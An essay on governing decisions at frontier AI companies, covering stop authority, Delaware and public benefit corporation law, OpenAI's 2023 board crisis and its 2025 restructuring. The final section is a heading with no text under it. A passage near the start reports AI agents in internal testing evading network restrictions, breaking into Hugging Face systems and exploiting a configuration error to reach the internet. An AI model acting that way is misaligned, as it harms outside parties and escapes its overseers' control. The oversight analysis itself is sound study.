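# Institutional design for high-stakes decisions about advanced AI and who leads it

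## The decisions at issue and what governing them requires

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their executives and directors decide when to train a more capable model, what staff may use it for before release, and whether outsiders get access at all. A bad decision could do serious harm. The gravest possibility is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they would not approve. Institutional design for these decisions means settling in advance who may make them, who may stop them, and on what authority.

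It is hard to say who can stop an AI company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked this on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, and found no single answer. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint four of the seven directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, found part of the answer in a separate company policy, which gives the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Sharma found it unclear how management, board and trust would settle a disagreement. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate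 decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can overrule a decision to release it.

### Six decisions and how far each is reversible

| Decision | Who normally takes it | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Chief executive and research leaders | High, as long as the model has not acted on outside systems; the money is gone |
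| Use a model internally | Research and security managers, often with no board vote | Staff can switch the model off but cannot undo what it has already done |
| Release a model | Chief executive, on a safety team's advice | Partial for a model the company hosts; none once anyone can download it |
| Pause training, use or release | Chief executive | Easy to lift, though the company does not get the time back |
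| Appoint or dismiss leaders | Board of directors | Easy on paper; staff and investors may resist or leave |
| Change the company's legal structure | Board and shareholders, sometimes with a regulator's consent | Very low, since those who gained rights would have to give them up |

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall them. A scheme that guards only the release decision, however, would miss harm that reaches outsiders well before release. Between May and July 2026, during OpenAI's internal training and testing, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic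 in May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July.

OpenAI then showed that a pause is feasible. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest deployment models. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September one of the company's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the restart announced on 23 October covered internal use as well as training. OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, so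 the episodes are little evidence of whether anyone could have forced a pause on an unwilling chief executive.

Decisions about leaders and legal structure are different in kind because they determine who makes all the other decisions. They can also go wrong quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned to the job within five days.

### How a company is governed

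The commercial arms of OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware, as many large companies are. Shareholders elect directors, usually once a year, and the directors form the board, which runs the company or oversees those who do. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions. The chief executive therefore answers to the board, which answers to whoever holds the votes to elect it.

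Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote by default, but a company's charter, its founding document, can give some shares more. Voting control means having enough votes to decide shareholder elections, however much of the company's value the holder owns. In an ordinary startup, outside investors tend to end up with voting control. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms insist on board seats and preferred shares in return for their money, and can hire and fire management through the board. The leading AI companies deliberately departed from this pattern.

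Two further rules explain how they could do so. Holders of a majority of shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. But where the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can vote to remove them without cause, under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter. A charter can therefore let a trust or a founder fill a block of board seats with directors whom other shareholders cannot remove without cause. To change the charter later, the board must propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it, as H2O's *DGCL Sec. 242* explains.

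Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the interests their office exists to serve. Delaware law divides this into a duty of loyalty, which forbids directors to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding. Courts are lenient about the duty of care. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors with no conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. The rule protects a board that holds back a profitable model on safety grounds, as well as one that releases the model after a reasonable look at the risks.

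A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out profits to owners. Its directors serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can usually step in if they stray from it. A nonprofit can still control a business. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, appoints every director of OpenAI's commercial company.

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This duty is hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors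 meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of sound judgment might approve.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*. A PBC short of cash had borrowed from two existing investors, and converting the loan into shares would raise their holding from about 25 to nearly 85 per cent. Other shareholders sued, alleging among other things that the directors had not tested the market properly. The judge dismissed the case, holding that directors selling control of a PBC do not have to pursue the best price alone, as directors of an ordinary company must. He left open how closely courts should examine such sales. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026)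 concludes that a disinterested, informed PBC board with a rational purpose should have significant protection. This is one ruling, about a financing, but it fits the wording of the statute. PBC status allows a board to give up profit for safety but does very little to make it do so.

### Five tests for a check on power

Company law settles who holds an office, but not whether that person could stop something in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a useful way to examine the second question. They distinguish technical control (whether anyone can monitor and shut down an AI system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people are in a position to decide to do so). From several bodies of governance theory, they draw four conditions for institutional control: authority, information, independence and accountability. Time constrains all four. Three of the paper's four authors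 work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the subject. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that the theories do not show that any particular remedy works. The four conditions and the time constraint are probably best read as a list of ways a check can fail.

The first requirement is stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, an internal use or a release, rather than just advise someone else to halt it. High-reliability organisations run hazardous technology with unusually few accidents, and researchers find that they protect dissent and let people interrupt routine work when a risk appears. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull the "andon cord" to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Most safety staff at AI companies can only recommend a stop.

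The need for information follows from principal–agent theory, which deals with cases where one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal), knows more, and may want something different. Frontier AI involves layers of these relationships, in which the public relies on governments, governments on companies, and boards on executives. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so a board can lawfully approve a release while knowing only what management chose to report. The standard warning comes from aviation, where the US regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

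Someone with authority and full information may still go along with a bad decision if their job depends on it. A checker's independence therefore depends largely on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and both firms collapsed. Full independence is probably not possible in AI, because outside supervisors need the company's cooperation to get any information, and many of the people able to understand that information have worked for an AI company or will.

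Timeliness is the requirement that AI makes hardest to meet. To control any system, someone must observe it, compare it with what they intended, and step in early enough to change the result. If the system moves faster than they can do this, the formal power to intervene is of little use. Stock exchanges address this by setting in advance the price fall that halts trading, so that nobody has to make the judgement in a panic. OpenAI took two months to get from first signs to understanding, which suggests how slow this process can be inside an AI company, even with full access.

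A stop has to last long enough for people to investigate, and a board is unlikely to order one if it would cause a cash crisis. Sharma proposes that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before any launch to see which computing bills and customer promises would fall due. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a press estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

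Theorists of public administration divide accountability into answerability, which is the obligation to explain a decision, and the consequences that can follow, such as a correction, a sanction or the loss of a post. Answerability changes little unless such consequences are possible. Under Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation, regulators should start with persuasion and escalate step by step, but the early steps work only if people believe the later ones will come. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. People with the power to stop an AI company should therefore have to account for not using that power as well as for using it.

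### The case against strong checks

Each of these conditions has drawbacks. A supervisor who sets the threshold for a stop too low will delay safe work, including medical and scientific uses that people are waiting for. Altman has argued that the world should accept some bad outcomes in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Oversight also has fixed costs, which the largest companies absorb most easily, so it can protect them from smaller rivals. Heavy personal liability pushes people towards the decision that is easiest to defend, much like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

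Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept the usual concern that people charged with protecting a company's mission will do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts, divestment by several US states and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and enabled the Israeli licensee to sell the ice cream there permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman. Their evidence comes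 from only three companies, and an ice-cream boycott is quite different from a decision to hold back a dangerous model, but the mechanism they describe, in which guardians who answer to nobody misjudge how others will react, could plausibly operate in both.

The objection that nobody elected the guardians is fair, but it also applies to the executives they would restrain. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, raises it against Altman, and cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow for safeguards. These results show public support for restraint, but not whom people would trust to impose it. Fried and Reiter would let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. That would address the complaint about accountability, but it would also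 let the people with most to lose from a delay remove whoever ordered it.

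## Removing and replacing a chief executive

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI on 17 November 2023 had the legal power to do so, but within five days he was back and three of them had lost their board seats. It is the best-documented attempt by a board to remove the head of a leading AI company, and court testimony in 2026 revealed much that outsiders could previously only guess.

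### The five days

OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. The charity had no shareholders, so investors could not vote out its directors, not even Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The three outsiders held no equity. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer service Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Sutskever voted with the outsiders, giving them the four votes needed for a majority.

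Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In a deposition in October 2025, he said it was not feasible until a series of departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The outside directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

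The four directors voted on a Friday to remove Altman, without Brockman in the meeting. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay as president. He resigned the same day.

The board named Murati interim chief executive, but she did not support its decision to remove Altman. She later testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Fan and Nguyen relay Brockman's account that she was the only member of management who knew beforehand. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing and much of its money, reportedly heard moments before the public did.

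By Saturday the board was reportedly discussing Altman's return. That weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in testimony covered by Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition he recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. On Sunday night the board declined to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

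Microsoft responded by offering jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fan and Nguyen give an earlier count of nearly 670 out of 700. Both figures are above 95 per cent. The letter demanded that every director resign, that two new lead independent directors join the board, and that Altman and Brockman return, as quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Murati signed it, as did Sutskever after apologising publicly.

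The staff also had money at stake. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's firing put the sale in doubt, according to *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor). *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was back on after his return, for up to $1 billion of stock and perhaps more. Divided evenly among 770 people, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each, though the actual amounts were surely uneven and some of the sellers may have been investors.

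Investors added to the pressure by exploring legal action, and some customers approached rival companies in case the turmoil continued. Rivals also tried to recruit OpenAI's staff, and the head of the software company Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay. According to Fortune (2023), Toner said an OpenAI lawyer told her that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign and the company fell apart. That reading of the law was contestable because a charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, which may not depend on its business surviving.

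The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Murati as chief technology officer. OpenAI announced a new board of three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point. Microsoft got a non-voting observer, according to Fortune (2023).

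### What the review found and what witnesses dispute

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry, or a chance for Altman to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the old directors had acted in good faith (O'Brien and Hadero).

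The committee answered to the board that the settlement had installed, which had an obvious interest in closing the matter. Sutskever, who still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he was deposed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

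Whether Altman misled the board is still in dispute. The fullest testimony came in May 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, and said there was no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her and others. Altman denied it, speaking of "misunderstandings" and saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also complained that the directors had given him hardly any justification (Quartz, 2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide who was telling the truth.

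Sutskever conceded under questioning that much of the long memo behind the dismissal was second-hand, which weakened it as evidence. He had not spoken to several of the people whose treatment it described, because it "didn't occur" to him, and he did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He called the process rushed and put this down to the board's inexperience. The accusations may still be true, and Murati has since repeated some of them under oath, but a board that has to persuade 770 people needs evidence it can defend to them.

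It is also unclear how much safety concerns contributed to the decision. WilmerHale found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Toner also said in 2023 that it was about trust. One source cited by Fan and Nguyen attributed the conflict to a split between commercial ambition and the nonprofit mission. But some of the complaints about candour concerned safety oversight. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board. (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children.) In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the internal body that reviewed models before release. The directors probably acted because they no longer believed what they were told, rather than because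 a particular model frightened them, but a board that cannot believe what it is told cannot oversee safety either.

### Why legal authority was not enough

A small game with invented numbers shows how a board can have the legal right to dismiss its chief executive and still lose. The board first decides whether to keep or dismiss the chief executive. Staff and investors, treated as one player, then accept the decision or start to leave. If they start to leave, the board either holds firm or reverses its decision.

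| What happens | Value to the board | Value to staff and investors |
|---|---|---|
| Board keeps the chief executive | 4 | 10 |
| Board dismisses, and staff and investors accept it | 8 | 6 |
| Board dismisses, they start to leave, board reverses | 2 | 10 |
| Board dismisses, they start to leave, board holds | 0 | 5 with a job offer elsewhere, 0 without |

In the last move, once people are leaving, the board gets 2 if it reverses the dismissal and 0 if it lets the company empty out, so it reverses. Staff and investors can foresee this, and they get 10 if the board reverses but only 6 if the dismissal stands, so they start to leave. A board that looked this far ahead would never dismiss the chief executive, because it would get 2 from dismissing and then reversing, and 4 from not dismissing.

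The directors in 2023 evidently expected acceptance. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. If the board believes the chance of acceptance is *q*, dismissal is worth 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which is more than 4 whenever *q* is above one third. The directors could therefore have favored dismissal without being certain of acceptance, because they overestimated its chance.

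Microsoft's offer mattered because nobody could be sure that the board would give in. On the Monday the board was still prepared to test whether employees would quit. Suppose employees put the chance that the board would hold at *p*. With the offer, leaving is worth 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is more than the 6 from accepting the dismissal as long as *p* is below 80 per cent. Without the offer, leaving is worth only 10(1 − *p*), so *p* must be below 40 per cent. The offer also solved a coordination problem that the game leaves out because it treats 770 people as one. An employee who walks out alone gives up a job and changes nothing, but a promise of a place for everybody makes it much safer to sign first.

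There are two main ways to change the result. The first is to make acceptance more attractive to staff and investors. If a respected successor, a convincing explanation and a protected share sale raised its value from 6 to 8, they would do better by leaving only when *p* was below 40 per cent, even with Microsoft's offer open. The second is to make it possible for the board to survive holding firm. If secure computing, money in the bank and a team willing to carry on raised the board's value for holding from 0 to 3, it would hold, because backing down is worth only 2. Staff and investors would foresee that and stay, because leaving would be worth 5 to them and accepting 6, so a board able to survive a walkout would probably not face one.

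The directors disagreed about that value of 0. By Sutskever's account, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission, and Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. A director who agrees with Toner puts a higher value on holding firm. Sutskever did not agree with her at the time, and he testified that if he had not changed sides "the company would be destroyed", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

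The game does not show whether the board should have won. Staff and investors defeated a legitimate check if Altman had misled the directors, but corrected a serious mistake if he had not. The payoffs could be the same in both cases, so it would be unwise to design rules under which the board always wins. It would be better for the outcome to depend more on the evidence and less on whether someone can hire 700 people over a weekend.

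### Settling the procedure in advance

Months before the dispute of November 2023, when nobody had to take sides, the board could have prepared most of what it later lacked.

Written grounds for removal are the simplest preparation. An AI company could list a few acts that would normally end a chief executive's tenure, such as knowingly giving the board false information about a safety test, bypassing a required review, or concealing a serious incident. Staff could then judge a dismissal against the list. The list would not cover Toner's "pattern of behavior", because a pattern consists of small incidents that nobody would think to include. A board that keeps a dated record of its questions and management's answers can document a pattern without relying on an executive's screenshots. The list should not be exhaustive, because a chief executive could then contest any dismissal that fell outside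 it.

Investigating first would have addressed WilmerHale's main criticism, but the investigation also has to be thorough. After too brief an investigation, McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee and let him keep a large severance package. The next year it found evidence of further relationships, sued him, and eventually recovered more than $100 million. However, McDonald's had a permanent successor in place the day it announced the dismissal, and the business carried on.

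An investigation takes time, which helps the person under investigation. WilmerHale's took about three months. Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the discussions disappear may have been unfair, but any board in this position has to plan for that risk. A board could suspend the chief executive on full pay, preserve the documents at once, and give outside investigators a deadline. The chief executive would get the evidence and a chance to reply before the final vote. A suspension is easier to reverse than a dismissal, which matters when the directors might be wrong. Suspending a founder as popular as Altman might still have set off the same revolt.

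Someone has to run the company until the board appoints a permanent replacement. Murati, the board's interim choice, had supplied much of its evidence but opposed its decision, and she held the post for two days. An interim successor should agree in writing beforehand to serve, and should preferably not be a source of the board's evidence. That person also needs practical control from the first hour, including authority over the computing accounts, the security staff and access to the model weights. The board could reconfirm its choice every year without publishing it, since a publicly named successor tends to become a rival to the chief executive.

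Scheduled reviews would make it less disruptive to discuss replacing a chief executive. If the independent directors assessed the chief executive every year, without the chief executive present, and voted on whether to continue, a critical discussion would not be newsworthy in itself. Sutskever waited a year or more for a board majority that would be receptive to his concerns. With a fixed review date, he might have had to raise them with a less receptive board, but he would have done so earlier, and others could have checked them. The drawback is that everyone would know when to lobby the directors.

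Contracts are harder to change, but they probably matter more, because they determine whether a board can realistically stand by its decision. A company could write the terms of an employee share sale so that buyers cannot withdraw merely because the board has lawfully replaced the chief executive. It could seek the same promise from lenders and computing suppliers. Investment funds often have the opposite arrangement, a "key person" clause that lets investors stop putting in money when a named manager leaves. Investors in AI companies would want compensation for giving up that protection. At the time, an executive at the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, which had not invested in OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the chaos there showed why it was "very difficult to underwrite these companies".

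A company might also ask its largest investor to promise not to hire its staff in bulk for, say, 90 days after a change of leader. That would have ruled out Microsoft's offer, but the law leaves little room for such promises. California voids most agreements that stop people from taking another job, and US competition authorities treat agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers as potentially illegal unless they are a necessary part of a genuine collaboration. Employees also have good reason to object, because the freedom to leave is one of the few powers they have over a board or chief executive who is making a mistake. Protecting the value of their shares if they stay seems fairer than making it harder for them to leave.

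### How banks vet and discipline their leaders

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain decided that boards alone should not judge whether senior bankers are fit for their jobs. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a bank needs regulators' approval before a new chief executive takes over. The regulators assess the candidate's honesty and reputation, competence, and personal financial soundness. Each senior manager also has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

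The regime also covers succession. A bank that unexpectedly loses a senior manager has been able to use an unapproved stand-in for a limited time, originally 12 weeks, so it has reason to keep a credible candidate ready. American rules focus more on removal. Federal regulators can remove a bank officer, but they must show misconduct, a harmful or self-enriching effect, and culpability such as personal dishonesty.

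The closest parallel to the dispute over Altman's candour is the case of Jes Staley, who ran Barclays. In 2019 he approved a letter to the Financial Conduct Authority that gave a misleading account of his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He left the bank in 2021. In 2023 the regulator decided to ban him from senior roles, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, nearly six years after the letter. The case shows that a public body can test evidence from both sides and reach a finding on whether a chief executive was honest, which no one has done at OpenAI. A fitness rule of this kind is too slow to resolve a crisis within a week, but it may deter dishonesty and keep a discredited executive from moving to a rival.

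Giving a government agency a veto over who leads an AI company would also carry political risks that are smaller in banking. Officials could use the veto to reward friends or to punish a company that refused government work. The statement of responsibilities is easier to adopt from banking, and a company could do so without a new law. The statement would name one person responsible for the accuracy of what the board is told about safety tests, and others responsible for securing the model weights and reporting incidents. That would also make grounds for removal easier to write, since the company would have already established who is responsible for a failure in each area.

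### Whether procedure protects incumbents

Steps that make a dismissal fairer also give a chief executive more warning and more ways to resist it. During a hearing, the executive has time to rally investors. Lawyers can dispute a list of grounds, and if there is a deadline, everyone knows how long they have to hold out. If the OpenAI directors had followed a fuller process, Altman might have stopped his dismissal before it took effect.

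Research on ordinary companies gives this objection some support. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor reported that large US companies fire about 2 per cent of their chief executives a year. His model matched that rate only if boards behaved as if each replacement cost shareholders at least $200 million, and he attributed most of that figure to entrenchment rather than any real cost. Boards' judgement is also uneven when they do act. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 3,365 departures and found that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives after an industry-wide downturn, which those executives could not have caused.

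The evidence on replacing chief executives is moderately encouraging. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2004) found that companies' accounting performance relative to their peers tended to worsen before a change of chief executive and improve afterwards, with larger gains where outsiders dominated the board. Some recovery is likely after any bad spell, even without a new chief executive. None of these studies covers a company whose staff can leave together for a rival within days. They also all measure financial results, and a board may be right to remove someone for withholding safety information even if profits then fall.

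The evidence suggests that boards should be warier of procedures that add hurdles before a removal vote than of those that prepare for what follows it. A named successor, protected shares and contracts that survive a change of leader make removal easier to carry through. Set grounds for dismissal and hearings can slow removal, so they should guide the board without limiting its power. Directors would keep the right to dismiss without cause at any time, but would have to explain in writing if they skipped the normal steps. They should skip those steps in an emergency, such as a chief executive ordering staff to ignore a halt.

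Removal procedures do little to constrain a chief executive with voting control, who can respond to a dismissal by electing a new board. Mark Zuckerberg has that control at Meta. The head of Google DeepMind is in nearly the opposite position, running a subsidiary whose parent, Alphabet, owns the computing and pays the staff in its own listed shares. Alphabet could therefore stand by a dismissal with far less to lose than OpenAI's directors.

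### What companies disclose in 2026

The arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic have made public mostly cover who chooses the directors. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the commercial company's directors under a memorandum with California's attorney general from the 2025 restructuring. Stokel-Walker notes that Anthropic's trust can also remove the directors it appoints. Those directors hold a majority of the seats, so they could outvote the rest on who should be chief executive. Neither arrangement settles who would run the company immediately after a chief executive is dismissed.

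OpenAI changed its governance after the 2023 crisis. With the review, it announced new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline and additional board committees. It did not announce a removal procedure or an interim successor, though it may well have both in private. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies do not have to publish much.

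A stock market listing brings a little more disclosure. Anthropic now has to report the departure of its chief executive within four business days and name whoever takes over, but US securities rules do not require it to give the reason. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, however, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director sends about it. The New York Stock Exchange also requires listed companies to adopt and publish guidelines that cover succession, including in an emergency, while Nasdaq has no equivalent rule. Companies can follow the New York rule in general terms, without naming possible successors. Keeping the names private is reasonable, but the case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker. Employees who know how their board would investigate a chief executive, and what would happen to their shares meanwhile,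 have less reason to sign a protest letter days after a removal.

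## A charity that controls the company: OpenAI since 2025

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors who would decide on any future dismissal of Sam Altman. The foundation is the original nonprofit under a new name. It formally has the final say over a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but its control in practice depends on whether its own directors are willing to use their power, and on who can act if they are not.

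### How a charity can control a business

A charity can control a company by owning most of its shares, or a smaller stake with extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, for instance, owns about 28 per cent of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77 per cent of the votes. US tax law discourages such control by private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company. A private foundation and its insiders can generally hold no more than 20 per cent of a business's voting stock between them, and the foundation must pay out about 5 per cent of its assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so neither rule applies.

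A US charity has no shareholders to watch its directors, so it depends mainly on state attorneys general to hold it to its purpose. Its directors can usually sue to enforce that purpose too, but donors and the public usually cannot. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions differ. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

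An attorney general can have both the power to block a charity's decision and a political interest in doing so. In 2002 a trust that supports a school for needy children announced that it would sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would hurt the local community and won an injunction, and the trust abandoned the sale. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that, after allowing for market movements, the announcement had raised Hershey's share price by more than 25 per cent and the cancellation had lowered it by nearly 12 per cent. They concluded that the intervention had served local voters at the expense of the children.

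### From research charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also reserved the right to govern AGI if OpenAI built it.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business and have the nonprofit make grants in areas such as health and education. Charities, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). By then it had already agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, under pressure from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings.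 The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025.

A former OpenAI employee and several lawyers who had opposed the original plan compare the three arrangements in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full, including management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
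| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2 per cent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a warrant |

The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many, so outsiders cannot tell whether the charity got a fair price for giving up its claim on profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain also worry that the warrant rewards the charity for speed when caution might serve the public better.

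Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Not For Private Gain agrees, but still considers the outcome worse than the old structure. Both judgements seem right, because the attorneys general recovered much of what OpenAI had proposed to take from the charity, but the charity's power over ordinary commercial decisions is now indirect.

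### What the Foundation can do

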